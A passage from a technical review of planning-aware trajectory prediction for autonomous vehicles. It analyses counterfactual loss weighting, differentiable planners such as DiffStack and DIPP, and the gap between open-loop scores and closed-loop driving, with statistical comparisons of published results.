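The woman at the kerb shows why the choice of the maximum matters. In the recording she walks on along the sidewalk, and the planner holds the car's speed. The predictor draws three futures for her. Two keep her on the sidewalk, while the third takes her into the road and makes the planner brake by an extra 3 m/s². Another pedestrian is walking behind the car:

| Agent | Change in the controls for each sample (m/s²) | Mean | Maximum |
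|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at the kerb | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Pedestrian behind the car | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predicting the path of the pedestrian behind more accurately can no longer make up for predicting the woman's path less accurately, because his path has zero weight. The patent application presents this zero weight as an advantage, since the predictor can use its capacity elsewhere. The weights Ivanovic and Pavone suggest, by contrast, never fall below 1.

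The mean weight shrinks as crossings become rarer. If the predictor gives the woman a 5% chance of crossing, the mean weight is 0.15 on average, so she counts for little even though a crossing would require hard braking. With ten samples, at least one contains a crossing 40% of the time, and the maximum weight is 1.2 on average, eight times the mean. Using the maximum therefore keeps training focused on people who might step out, including all those who don't.

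A high weight does not itself push the predictor towards expecting a crossing. It makes the recorded path count for more, whatever that path was, and if the woman walked on, the update raises the probability of walking on. The predictor learns to expect crossings from the recordings in which people do cross:

| Predicted chance of crossing | What she does | Average mean weight | Average maximum of ten |
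|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Walks on | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| 5% | Crosses | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| 20% | Walks on | 0.60 | 2.68 |
| 20% | Crosses | 2.40 | 3.00 |

An actual crossing gets nearly full weight with either method. The maximum mainly adds weight to uneventful cases that could have gone differently, which the predictor needs in order to learn to distinguish people who cross from people who only walk near the kerb.

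A drawback of the maximum is that a single implausible sample can determine an agent's weight, and drawing more samples can raise that weight but never lower it. If the predictor never samples a crossing and the pedestrian does not cross in the recording, the pedestrian's weight is zero with either method.

### The simulated street

McAllister and colleagues tested their objectives in closed loop on the CARLA street with the 45 mph limit, using the car-following formula as the planner. Each simulated pedestrian has a distant destination on the sidewalk and heads for a point 4 metres along the way. Random noise moves this point sideways at every step, so pedestrians weave. The amount of noise and the chance of stopping vary by type of pedestrian. A pedestrian is more likely to cross when walking towards the road, and much more likely when already close to it.

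At test time, the researchers raised the crossing probability to make the task harder, so crossings were more frequent than in training.

Most of the models use R2P2, an existing predictor that builds a path three seconds ahead in 30 steps and can represent several distinct futures. The counterfactual weights use ten sampled futures per pedestrian in training, but during the test drives the planner gets only one per pedestrian at a time. The attention models use a different network, so the fair comparison for attention weights is with the same network trained without them.

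Two other baselines use weights based on the gradient of the planner's controls, instead of the gradient of its cost as in Ivanovic and Pavone's planning sensitivity. One takes the gradient at the predicted path and the other at the true path. The experiment used a differentiable planner to make this comparison possible.

The oracle samples five futures per pedestrian from the distribution that moves the simulated pedestrians, rather than from a trained predictor. The planner reacts to whichever future would cross the car's path nearest to the car.

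Each model drove 100 runs of 200 metres:

| Model | Success | Collisions | Speed (m/s) | Jerk (m/s³) | ADE (m) | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2P2, plain likelihood | 89% | 11 | 9.97 | 8.92 | 2.09 | 0.59 |
| R2P2, control error alone | 85% | 14 | 10.45 | 6.65 | 3.48 | 0.63 |
| R2P2, gradient weight at predicted path | 94% | 4 | 9.53 | 8.21 | 1.98 | 0.60 |
| R2P2, gradient weight at true path | 91% | 9 | 9.74 | 8.74 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
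| R2P2, mean counterfactual weight | 93% | 7 | 8.86 | 9.26 | 2.29 | 0.58 |
| R2P2, maximum counterfactual weight | 99% | 1 | 9.46 | 7.89 | 2.14 | 0.55 |
| Attention network, unweighted | 89% | 11 | 13.79 | 4.48 | 2.61 | 0.63 |
| Attention network, attention weights | 91% | 9 | 14.36 | 4.22 | 2.58 | 0.64 |
| Oracle | 98% | 2 | 10.54 | 6.80 | 1.58 | 0.51 |

Only 3 of the 900 runs ended because the car was too slow, so nearly every failure was a collision.

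### Which differences exceed chance

With 100 runs per model, a few collisions more or less could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two equally safe models would differ at least this much by chance:

| Comparison | Collisions | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight and control error alone | 1 and 14 | 0.0006 |
| Maximum weight and plain likelihood | 1 and 11 | 0.005 |
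| Maximum weight and gradient at true path | 1 and 9 | 0.02 |
| Maximum weight and mean weight | 1 and 7 | 0.06 |
| Maximum weight and gradient at predicted path | 1 and 4 | 0.37 |
| Maximum weight and oracle | 1 and 2 | 1.00 |
| Gradient at predicted path and plain likelihood | 4 and 11 | 0.10 |
| Mean weight and plain likelihood | 7 and 11 | 0.46 |
| Control error alone and plain likelihood | 14 and 11 | 0.67 |
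| Attention weights and unweighted attention | 9 and 11 | 0.81 |

The maximum weight beats plain likelihood by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for the five alternatives to plain likelihood tried on R2P2, which raises the p-value from 0.005 to about 0.025. The experiment does not show that the maximum weight is safer than the gradient weight at the predicted path, or that attention weights prevent any collisions. A single collision also does not establish a rate of 1%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 5.4%.

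The test treats the 100 drives as independent and accounts only for chance variation among them. Two predictors trained with the same objective can also differ because of their random starting values, and McAllister and colleagues don't report repeated training runs to measure how much. If that variation is large, even the difference between 1 and 11 collisions is less certain than the test suggests.

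Among the trained predictors, the one using the maximum weight also had the lowest control error, at 0.55 compared with 0.59 for plain likelihood. With standard errors of about 0.01, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The oracle, which knows the true probabilities, had a control error of 0.51, so the maximum weight closed about half the gap between plain likelihood and the oracle. Even the oracle's error is sizeable because nobody can know which pedestrians will decide to cross.

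### Why control error alone did badly

McAllister and colleagues trained one predictor only to minimise control error, but its control error was 0.63, worse than the 0.59 of a predictor trained without information from the planner. Its ADE was also worse, at 3.48 metres compared with 2.09, whereas the predictor trained with the maximum weight had an ADE of 2.14 metres.

The objective's weaknesses are a plausible explanation. When a small change to a predicted path leaves the controls unchanged, the objective provides no signal for improving the predictor. It can also reward a prediction that produces the right controls for the wrong reason, such as predicting that the wrong person will cross, and such coincidences are unlikely to recur on a new drive. Weighted likelihood avoids these problems because the recorded path is always the target, and the planner affects only how much that path counts.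 Donti and colleagues' advice to mix likelihood with task loss is consistent with this explanation.

The small change in ADE is more surprising, because many pedestrians get no weight in counterfactual training. But all the pedestrians walk by similar rules and the predictor uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from people near the car's path also applies to people behind it. Less of this learning might carry over to real traffic, where a cyclist approaching from behind may move quite differently from the pedestrians ahead.

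Lower speed alone does not explain the result. The car drove more slowly with both weighted R2P2 models that use counterfactuals than with the plain one, which gave it more time to stop. But it was slowest with the mean weight, at 8.86 metres per second, and still hit seven pedestrians. With the oracle, it drove faster than with any of the R2P2 models and hit two.

### Weighted likelihood and exaggerated risk

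Part of the benefit may come from predictors that overestimate how often people cross. The counterfactual weight depends on what the pedestrian really did, and weights of this kind distort probabilities. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain this for forecasts of extreme events. If $g(y)$ is the true probability density of an outcome and a log score has the weight $w(y)$, the forecast with the best expected score is not $g$ but

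$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

A forecaster can therefore get a better expected score by exaggerating the probabilities of outcomes with high weights. The score is no longer proper, meaning that an honest forecast doesn't get the best expected score.

Consider a group of pedestrians whose past movements look the same, of whom a share $r$ will cross. Crossings have the average weight $w_c$ and uneventful walks the average weight $w_s$. Training then settles where the predicted chance of crossing is

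$$p = \frac{r\,w_c}{r\,w_c + (1-r)\,w_s}.$$

The weights themselves depend on $p$. With the mean, $w_c$ is proportional to $1-p$ and $w_s$ to $p$. With the maximum of ten samples, they are proportional to $1-p^{10}$ and $1-(1-p)^{10}$. Solving for $p$ gives:

| True share who cross | Prediction with plain likelihood | With the mean weight | With the maximum of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
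| 1% | 1% | 9% | 3% |

The maximum distorts the prediction less than the mean, because the maximum also gives substantial weight to people who might have crossed but did not. The driving results fit this pattern, since compared with plain likelihood, the mean weight reduced speed and raised ADE more than the maximum did. These results come from only two models on one street, but their agreement with the pattern suggests that the distortion is real.

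Exaggerating the risk that a pedestrian would cross was likely to help in this experiment. The researchers had raised the crossing rate for the test, so a predictor with accurate probabilities for the training data would underestimate the danger. The planner also received only one sampled future per pedestrian at a time, so if a pedestrian had a 10% chance of crossing, about nine samples out of ten would not include the crossing.

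*RAP*, a follow-up study by Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022), supports this explanation. Four of its five authors had worked on the control-aware objectives. The study makes a trained predictor deliberately pessimistic by adding a component that shifts its samples towards futures with a high cost for the ego vehicle. The shift is just large enough that the average cost of the new samples matches the average cost of the worst few percent of the original ones.

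They tested this in a simple simulation with one pedestrian crossing in front of the car, and reduced the pedestrian's average speed by 25% at test time. With an ordinary predictor and planner, a cost based on time-to-collision rose from 0.23 to 0.44. The pessimistic predictor kept it at 0.34, even when the planner received only one sample. An ordinary predictor with a planner that allowed for risk reached 0.37 with 64 samples but 0.46 with one. A pessimistic predictor is thus most useful when conditions get worse and samples are few, as they were on McAllister and colleagues' street.

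A pessimistic bias also makes the predictor less accurate. On the Waymo data, the strongly pessimistic version had a minFDE of 10.1 metres over 16 samples, compared with 3.8 metres for the unbiased predictor. If the test conditions were milder than the training data, the same bias would mostly make the car brake for people who stay on the sidewalk. Testing McAllister and colleagues' models at the original crossing rate would show how much of the improvement depends on the harder test.

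There are ways to emphasise crossings without exaggerating them. Lerch and colleagues describe the censored likelihood score, which for a weight $w(y)$ between 0 and 1 is

$$-w(y)\log f(y) - \big(1-w(y)\big)\log\Big(1-\int w(z)f(z)\,dz\Big).$$

If the weight is 1 for paths that enter the road and 0 for all others, the predictor has to get the total probability of entering the road right and predict the details of those paths accurately. It doesn't have to predict the details of paths that stay off the road. A forecast that matches the true probabilities gets the best expected score. To use this score, the weights would have to depend on the path the road user actually took, not on paths sampled from the predictor.

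Attention weights avoid the distortion differently, by depending only on the past. Two pedestrians with the same past therefore get the same weight whatever they do next, and the best prediction for them is still the true probability. The car with attention weights was no slower than the one without them, but it was not measurably safer.

### One kind of street and one size of network

All the results come from one type of scenario, in which a car drives straight along a street and controls only its speed. McAllister and colleagues say that choosing a clear best method would require tests in other settings. They also assume that other agents do not react to the ego vehicle. That may be reasonable for these simulated pedestrians, whose rules for crossing depend on their position and walking direction. But it fails where drivers negotiate with each other, as does the similar assumption behind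 PKL. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of prediction benchmarks, most of which do not let the forecast depend on what the ego vehicle plans to do.

The experiment also lacks a baseline with weights that ignore the planner. On a straight street, a rule that gives more weight to pedestrians ahead of the car and close to the kerb might work as well as weights that take ten extra planner runs per person to compute. *SafeShift* (2023) uses weights of this type, multiplying each agent's loss by a safety score computed without a planner. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) uses a simpler rule that multiplies any squared position error above a threshold by a constant, so a large error about someone behind the car is penalised as much as an equally large one about someone in front. Counterfactual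 weights should have their greatest advantage over such rules at complicated junctions, where it is hard to specify in advance which road users matter, so an experiment on a straight street could not show that advantage.

Any weighting may also matter less for large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights on training examples influence a deep network early in training, but that this influence fades if the network can fit all its training data. Some common training techniques, such as penalising large parameters, restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached a similar conclusion on small artificial datasets and images. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026), which trains a network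 to copy a controller, gives the same warning, because a sufficiently large model can make the loss small on every example, whatever its weight.

Predicting pedestrians differs from classifying images because two people with the same past can do different things, so no network can be certain about both. The planner's weights then still determine the predicted probabilities. But a large network with detailed inputs may rarely receive the same past twice, and could memorise each person's path instead. One version of the predictor in the patent application takes only three past positions as input and has three layers of neurons. A network that small cannot memorise much, so the planner's weights have a lasting influence on what it learns. McAllister and colleagues did not test whether the reduction in collisions persists with a larger network.

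## Training prediction through the planner itself

A weight determines how much an agent's error counts in training, but the prediction still moves towards the recorded path. If the planner is differentiable, training can also use the derivative of a planning loss, which shows which way each predicted position should move to improve the plan. McAllister and colleagues avoided this approach because many real planners are not differentiable, but others have built planners that are.

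### The chain rule through a planner

Suppose the planner chooses the control $u$ that minimises a cost $C$, given the prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$u^*(\hat{y}) = \arg\min_u C(u, \hat{y}).$$

A planning loss $L$ rates this choice, for example by its distance from what a human driver did. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predictor's parameters $\theta$ is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u^*}\;\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial \hat{y}}\;\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}.$$

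The middle factor is the difficult one, because $u^*$ comes from a search and not from a formula. But at the minimum, the slope $\partial C/\partial u$ is zero. It remains zero at the new minimum when $\hat{y}$ changes slightly, so its total derivative with respect to $\hat{y}$ is also zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial u^2}\,\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial \hat{y}} + \frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial u\,\partial \hat{y}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial u^*}{\partial \hat{y}} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial u^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial u\,\partial \hat{y}} .$$

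This is implicit differentiation. It works however the planner found the minimum.

As an example, let $u$ be the point on the lane that the ego vehicle will reach in three seconds, and let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted position of the car ahead at that time. At its preferred speed the ego vehicle would reach 40 metres, but the planner also wants to stay 10 metres behind the other car and gives this three times the weight:

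$$C(u,\hat{y}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(u-40)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\big(u-(\hat{y}-10)\big)^2 .$$

The two second derivatives are 4 and −3, so $\partial u^*/\partial\hat{y} = 3/4$. Solving for the minimum directly gives $u^* = 2.5 + 0.75\,\hat{y}$, which has the same slope. If the predictor puts the other car at 42 metres when it is actually at 38, the planner aims for 34 metres instead of 31. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^*-31)^2$, the derivative with respect to the control is 3, and the derivative with respect to the prediction is $3 \times 0.75 = 2.25$. Because the latter is positive, training moves the predicted position back towards the ego vehicle. The derivative would be zero for an agent that does not appear in the cost.

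The target of the loss determines where this movement stops. *DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) uses a hindsight cost, the planner's own cost computed with the true futures instead of the predicted ones. This cost differs from regret only by a constant, and in the example it is lowest when the prediction is exactly right.

With an imitation loss, training can instead bias the prediction to make up for a planner that follows less cautiously than the human. If the human driver ended up at 30 metres, the planner matches this only when the predicted position is 36.7 metres, so training pulls the prediction 1.3 metres past the truth. Adding the squared prediction error with equal weight reduces this shift to about half a metre.

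### What has to be smooth

The derivation requires the cost to have continuous second derivatives near the minimum. The second derivative with respect to the control must be positive; otherwise, the minimum could be a flat stretch with no single best control. The solver must also have reached the minimum, since the formula assumes the slope there is zero.

Limits on the controls can remove the training signal. Suppose the ego vehicle cannot stop before 33 metres even with full braking. The planner then chooses 33 metres for every predicted position below 40.7 metres, so the derivative in that range is zero and training gets no signal about whether the prediction was right. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the zero-slope condition to problems with such limits, and solvers can differentiate them in the same way.

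Discrete choices are a bigger obstacle. A planner that picks the cheapest path from a list keeps the same path while the prediction changes a little, and then suddenly switches. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it does not exist. Karkus and colleagues replace the choice during training with a probability for each candidate path $n$, based on its cost $C_n$:

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\beta C_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\beta C_m}}, \qquad L_{\text{plan}} = -\log p_{n^*}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial C_n} = \beta\big(\mathbb{1}[n=n^*] - p_n\big).$$

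Here $n^*$ is the candidate the planner should have picked, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour low-cost paths. Suppose the woman at the kerb crosses, so the planner should brake, but it gives holding speed a cost of 1 and braking a cost of 2. With $\beta = 1$, holding speed has a probability of 0.73. The derivatives of the loss are −0.73 for the cost of holding speed and +0.73 for the cost of braking, so training changes her predicted path in whatever way raises the cost of holding speed relative to braking.

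If the two costs were swapped, the planner would already brake, but the loss would still be 0.31. Unlike regret, this loss keeps changing the prediction after the decision is right.

A loss over candidate paths needs only a function that rates those paths. The rest of the planner can stay unknown, so one predictor could serve several planners that judge paths by similar criteria, as long as the rating function reflects those criteria.

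Huang et al. (2023) jointly train a predictor and a cost function for a planner that searches a tree of possible manoeuvres. The predictor forecasts how other agents will move given each ego plan, so the method does not assume that they ignore the ego vehicle, as McAllister et al. had to.

### Prediction, planning and control in DiffStack

DiffStack is a chain of components through which a planning loss can reach the predictor:

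1. Trajectron++ predicts up to 25 possible paths for one vehicle near the ego vehicle.
2. The planner generates candidate ego paths along the nearby lanes, using eight accelerations and three sideways offsets per lane, and discards those that the car could not follow.
3. It picks the candidate with the lowest cost. The cost covers closeness to other agents, distance from the goal, position and heading in the lane, and control effort.
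4. A controller refines this path by repeatedly solving a simpler problem with a quadratic cost, for at most five rounds.

The derivative through the controller comes from the KKT conditions of the last quadratic problem. If the controller has not converged, training skips that gradient. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary prediction loss, the planning loss over candidates, and a control loss on the final path.

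Karkus and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, with four seconds of past movement and three seconds of future. They compared it with ordinary training and with two kinds of weighted training. One weights examples by how close the agent comes to the ego vehicle, and the other by Ivanovic and Pavone's cost gradient, taken at the true future. The last two columns are multiplied by 100 and measured relative to a planner that ignores the predicted vehicle, so lower is better:

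| Training | ADE (m) | NLL | Planning loss | Hindsight cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 1.32 | 0.42 | −3.76 | −1.61 |
| Weighted by distance | 1.34 | 1.19 | −4.04 | −1.68 |
| Weighted by cost gradient | 1.43 | −1.06 | −4.29 | −1.77 |
| DiffStack without prediction loss | 1.37 | 8.01 | −5.13 | −1.87 |
| DiffStack | 1.27 | 0.38 | −5.13 | −1.86 |
| True futures instead of predictions | – | – | −7.56 | −2.25 |

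Compared with ordinary training, DiffStack closed 39% of the gap in hindsight cost between predictions and true futures. The standard errors over five training runs were 0.04 and 0.05, so this improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. DiffStack's advantage over weighting by cost gradient is much less certain, because the difference of 0.09 is only slightly larger than its standard error. Weighting alone achieved about two thirds of DiffStack's improvement. DiffStack is clearly better on the planning loss, but it also trains on that loss directly.

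Without the prediction loss, the most likely path was still about as accurate as before, but the probabilities became very poor. Karkus and colleagues explain that their cost function ignores how widely the predictions spread, because it uses only the average squared distance to each agent over its predicted paths. If the woman at the kerb will be 4 metres from the car with probability 0.8 and in its way with probability 0.2, the average is 12.8 square metres. A single path that certainly passes about 3.6 metres away gives the same average, so training on the planning loss alone cannot make the predictor distinguish the two situations.

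DiffStack's most likely predicted path was accurate, whereas McAllister and colleagues' predictor, trained on control error alone, had a far worse ADE than normal. This is probably because DiffStack predicts only one vehicle, close to the ego vehicle, and uses the true futures of all the others. Nearly every training example therefore affects the plan, whereas most pedestrians on McAllister and colleagues' simulated street did not. Because DiffStack predicts only one vehicle, the experiment does not show how a planning loss would divide the predictor's accuracy among the agents in a crowded scene.

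Karkus and colleagues also varied the weight on the two planning losses. Multiplying both by five improved the hindsight cost only from −1.86 to −1.89, but raised the ADE from 1.27 to 1.64 metres. Dividing them by five gave a hindsight cost of −1.81 and an ADE of 1.28 metres. A modest weight on the planning losses therefore gave most of the benefit, and increasing it further mainly made the forecasts worse.

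In the closed-loop test, the car drove for ten seconds in recorded scenes while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. DiffStack improved the driving, with a total cost of −4.37 compared with 0.87 for ordinary training, on the same relative scale. Almost four fifths of the improvement came from lane keeping, where the cost fell from 8.91 to 4.84, and the rest came from gentler steering and acceleration. The ordinary predictor often forecast intrusions that made the car swerve unnecessarily. The collision term hardly differed, at −8.20 and −8.21, so the result is not evidence of fewer collisions.

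### Learning the cost as well as the predictions

A planner can drive badly with perfect predictions if its cost function is wrong. Karkus and colleagues therefore also trained the cost function's weights to imitate human drivers, keeping the collision weight fixed for safety. This reduced the mean squared distance from the human path from 0.38 to 0.32 square metres. Training the predictor through the planner had reduced it by only 0.024 square metres compared with ordinary training. The researchers suggest that their cost function was too simple to capture human driving and that close interactions are rare in ordinary traffic, so predictions seldom matter.

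*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains a prediction network and a planner together in a system called DIPP. The network forecasts three joint futures for the ego vehicle and its ten nearest neighbours. The planner starts from the network's forecast of the ego vehicle's path and adjusts it to reduce a cost that covers speed, comfort, lane position, traffic lights and distance from other agents. The cost weights for traffic lights and distance are fixed at high values, and the system learns the rest.

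The planner uses the Gauss–Newton method, which at each step approximates the cost with a quadratic and moves part of the way to the quadratic's minimum. Every step is differentiable, so the loss can be backpropagated through the steps. Training uses only two steps, each covering 40% of the remaining distance. In the car-following example, two steps cover 64% of the way to the minimum, so the plan's derivative with respect to the predicted position falls from 0.75 to 0.48. The other 36% of the plan comes from the starting path. Training can therefore reduce the planning loss by improving the starting path instead of the forecasts of other agents. Replacing the starting path with zero acceleration and steering raised the average planning error from 1.58 to 2.67 metres.

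The loss has four terms: the error of the joint future closest to the truth, a term for the futures' probabilities, the distance between the planned and human paths, and a small share of the planning cost. During training the planner receives the future closest to the truth, but on the road it must use the most probable one. The planning loss therefore does not train the probabilities that determine which future the planner uses on the road.

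Huang and colleagues trained DIPP on a tenth of the Waymo dataset, about 10,000 scenes. They compared it with networks that imitate human paths directly, and with the same planner using a separately trained predictor and a cost set by hand. The closed-loop test replayed 100 recorded scenes:

| System | Planning error at 3 s (m) | Prediction ADE (m) | Closed-loop collisions | Closed-loop runs off the route |
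|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.42 | – | 40 | 60 |
| Imitation with prediction as a second task | 0.89 | 0.773 | 42 | 58 |
| Separate predictor, planner with hand-set cost | 1.25 | 0.766 | 7 | 0 |
| DIPP | 1.19 | 0.740 | 5 | 0 |

The planner made a large difference in closed loop, because neither imitation network finished a scene. The benefit of joint training is much less clear. If the jointly and separately trained systems were equally safe, a difference at least as large as 5 versus 7 collisions would occur 77% of the time. DIPP also differs from the separate system in its learned cost, so even a larger gap could not be attributed to the predictions alone.

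Other experiments changed how much the prediction task counted, or replaced the predictor altogether. The planning error here is the average at one, three and five seconds, in open loop:

| Version of DIPP | Planning error (m) | Prediction error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.583 | 0.740 |
| Prediction loss multiplied by five | 1.837 | 0.733 |
| Prediction loss divided by five | 1.642 | 1.244 |
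| Agents assumed to keep their speed and turn rate | 1.811 | 1.871 |
| True futures | 1.388 | – |

Dividing the weight on the prediction loss by five made the forecasts 68% worse but the plans only 4% worse. Multiplying it by five barely improved the forecasts and harmed the plans about as much as removing the learned predictor did. Huang and colleagues think the heavier prediction loss overwhelmed the training signals for the starting path and the cost function.

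A good predictor mattered more in closed loop. Assuming that other road users kept a constant speed and turn rate raised the number of failed runs from 5 to 19 out of 100, which is unlikely to be chance. Using their true futures gave 6 failures, so more accurate forecasts would probably not have helped in these scenes.

In one case, DIPP wrongly predicted that a cyclist would move in front of the car, but the error was useful because the planner slowed down much as the human driver had. Huang and colleagues compare such forecasts to a driver's beliefs about what others might do. The planner receives only one future, so the predictor can make it allow for a possible danger only by forecasting that the danger will happen.

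### Forecasts inside end-to-end systems

An end-to-end system trains every stage, from sensor data to the planned path, to improve driving. Some keep hand-designed parts. *MIND-Stack* (2025), for instance, describes a differentiable stack that runs on a real vehicle and uses a control loss to train the component that estimates the vehicle's position. Most, however, are large neural networks in which an explicit list of predicted paths is optional.

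In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, an early design, the network forecasts which parts of the road will be occupied, and the planner uses this forecast in its cost function. An engineer can therefore see on a map what a plan's collision cost corresponds to.

A network can also learn prediction as an auxiliary task, an extra training output that improves the features it shares with the planner. *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which predicting nearby agents let a planner learn from less data. Huang and colleagues' two imitation networks test the effect directly. Adding prediction cut the planning error at three seconds by 37% and open-loop collisions from 5.5% to 3.9%. But the network still failed every closed-loop scene, so better features did not stop small errors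 from building up as the car drove.

*CarPLAN* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the future displacement between the ego vehicle and each nearby agent or map element. The component that makes these predictions runs only during training, so it adds no computing time while the car drives, but there is also no forecast to inspect. On a standard set of nuPlan scenarios in which other vehicles react, CarPLAN scored 84.6 and the earlier planner PLUTO scored 80.0. CarPLAN also has a new decoder that switches between specialised subnetworks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prediction task.

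Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanWAM*, go further and let the planning loss decide what a forecast contains. Training has two stages:

1. One branch of the network receives camera images from the next four seconds and compresses them into 256 lists of numbers. The planner uses these to generate 64 candidate paths and choose one. Apart from a small term that keeps the lists varied, only the planning losses determine what they contain.
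2. A second branch learns to predict the same numbers from past images alone, while the planning losses continue to train it. Only this branch runs when the car drives.

They compared this with other kinds of forecast on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores planned paths from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort:

| Information about the future | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 93.4 |
| Forecast trained to reproduce general image features | 93.5 |
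| Forecast shaped by the planning loss | 93.8 |
| First branch, which sees the real future | 95.0 |

The forecast shaped by planning gave a quarter of the improvement that came from knowing the actual future, and the general forecast gave almost none. This supports the idea that the content of a forecast matters, but the scores differ by only a few tenths of a point and are reported without their spread over training runs. The forecast helped mainly with choosing between paths. Using it only to choose paths gave a score of 93.7, while using it only to generate them gave 93.5.

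Explicit information about other agents may also help a planner less than expected. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) exchanged the inputs of PLUTO, which normally receives the true states of objects, and VAD, an end-to-end system that uses cameras. PLUTO's closed-loop driving score in CARLA fell only from 64.7 to 61.4 when it used features from VAD's perception network. VAD's score rose from 44.3 to 48.8 with the true states, but changes to its internal design and training raised it to 56.4 without them. The exchanged inputs describe the present scene, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts. Still, they suggest that a planner can receive hidden features instead of a readable list of objects without driving much worse.

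### Readability, testing and reuse

A drawback is that PlanWAM's forecast has no positions in it, so nobody can calculate its ADE or check whether it contains a particular cyclist. Xu and colleagues report that the second branch's output has a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the first branch's, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction. This shows that the second branch learned its task, but not whether either branch represents the cyclist. If the car hits someone, an engineer cannot easily find out whether the system failed to predict that person's movement or predicted it and planned badly.

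DiffStack and DIPP still produce paths that people can read, but after training with a planning loss, a path may no longer be the model's best estimate of where a road user will go. An engineer who finds DIPP's false forecast about the cyclist cannot tell from the forecast alone whether it is a mistake or a way of making the planner slow down. Keeping a substantial prediction loss limits this problem, and in both systems it did so with little or no harm to the plans.

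Training through the planner also makes separate tests of the components less informative. Karkus and colleagues shifted all the predictor's training targets by 1 metre to imitate two mismatched components. With ordinary training, the plans were worse than if the planner had ignored the other vehicle. Adding the planning losses brought the hindsight cost back to −1.61, the same as ordinary training with correct targets. They present this as an advantage because engineers do not have to tune the connection by hand. But good driving then no longer shows that each component works. A test of the plans alone would have missed the fault, even though the predictor still had an ADE of 2.01 metres, compared with 1.32 for ordinary training on correct targets.

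A predictor that compensates for one planner may be wrong for another. In the car-following example, suppose the human driver ended up at 32 metres, slightly closer to the car ahead than the planner would go. Imitation training without a prediction loss would then teach the predictor to put the car ahead at 39.3 metres, although it is really at 38. A new planner that always kept exactly 10 metres behind the predicted position would follow 1.3 metres too closely.

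DIPP's results offer weak evidence that its forecasts adapted to its own planner. When a hand-tuned cost function replaced the learned one, DIPP's average planning error rose from 1.58 to 1.83 metres. Its prediction error stayed at exactly 0.740, which suggests that the researchers did not retrain the predictor after changing the cost function. The separately trained predictor, also used with a hand-set cost function, had a lower average planning error of 1.65 metres, though the two hand-set cost functions may not have been identical. A direct test would run predictors trained through one planner with several others. Without such a test, a company that changes its planner would have to retrain the predictor and then check both again.

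## Whether better scores mean better driving

Philion and colleagues defended PKL by citing its agreement with human judgement, and Ivanovic and Pavone illustrated their metric with examples. Neither group showed that a car drives better when its detector or predictor scores better. To test this, researchers have to let the same car drive with each of several predictors and compare its driving with their scores. The few studies that do this agree that ADE on recorded data poorly predicts how well a car drives, but they disagree about why.

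### The dynamics gap

Suppose a recording shows the ego vehicle slowing down and a waiting driver pulling out of a side street. A prediction that the driver would wait is therefore wrong and has a large ADE. But a car acting on that prediction would have kept its speed, and the driver might well have waited, making the prediction right. Or the driver might have pulled out anyway and caused a crash. The recording doesn't show which would have happened, because the car slowed down in it.

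Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this problem the dynamics gap. It is the difference between recorded traffic and the traffic that arises when the ego vehicle drives on a given predictor's output. They split the probability of the next state $s_{t+1}$ into two factors:

$$T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t) = T_1\big(s^{\text{ego}}_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t\big)\;T_2\big(s^{\text{others}}_{t+1}\mid s_t\big).$$

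Here $a_t$ is the prediction, $T_1$ describes how the planner moves the ego vehicle in response to it, and $T_2$ describes how the other agents move. A recording replaces $T_1$ with a replay $\hat{T}_1$, which returns the recorded ego position whatever the predictor outputs. The dynamics gap is $T_1 - \hat{T}_1$. It begins with the ego vehicle but soon affects the other agents too. If the ego vehicle drives 2 metres per second slower than it did in the recording, it is 10 metres behind its recorded position after five seconds, and the other agents have to react to a different situation.

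An open-loop metric is an average of some quantity $m$ over recorded states:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{recording}}\big[m(s, a)\big].$$

ADE, PKL, TIP and control error differ in $m$ but are computed on the same states. Making a metric planning-aware therefore cannot close the dynamics gap, as Tran and colleagues point out about PKL and the control-aware objectives. Their criticism applies to how these methods compute scores and weights, although McAllister and colleagues also tested the resulting predictors by driving with them in CARLA.

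### Eight predictors in reactive traffic

Tran and colleagues measured the gap in SUMMIT, a simulator based on CARLA that fills real road layouts with dense traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. They trained their predictors on data from the same simulator, so differences between real and simulated traffic could not distort the comparison.

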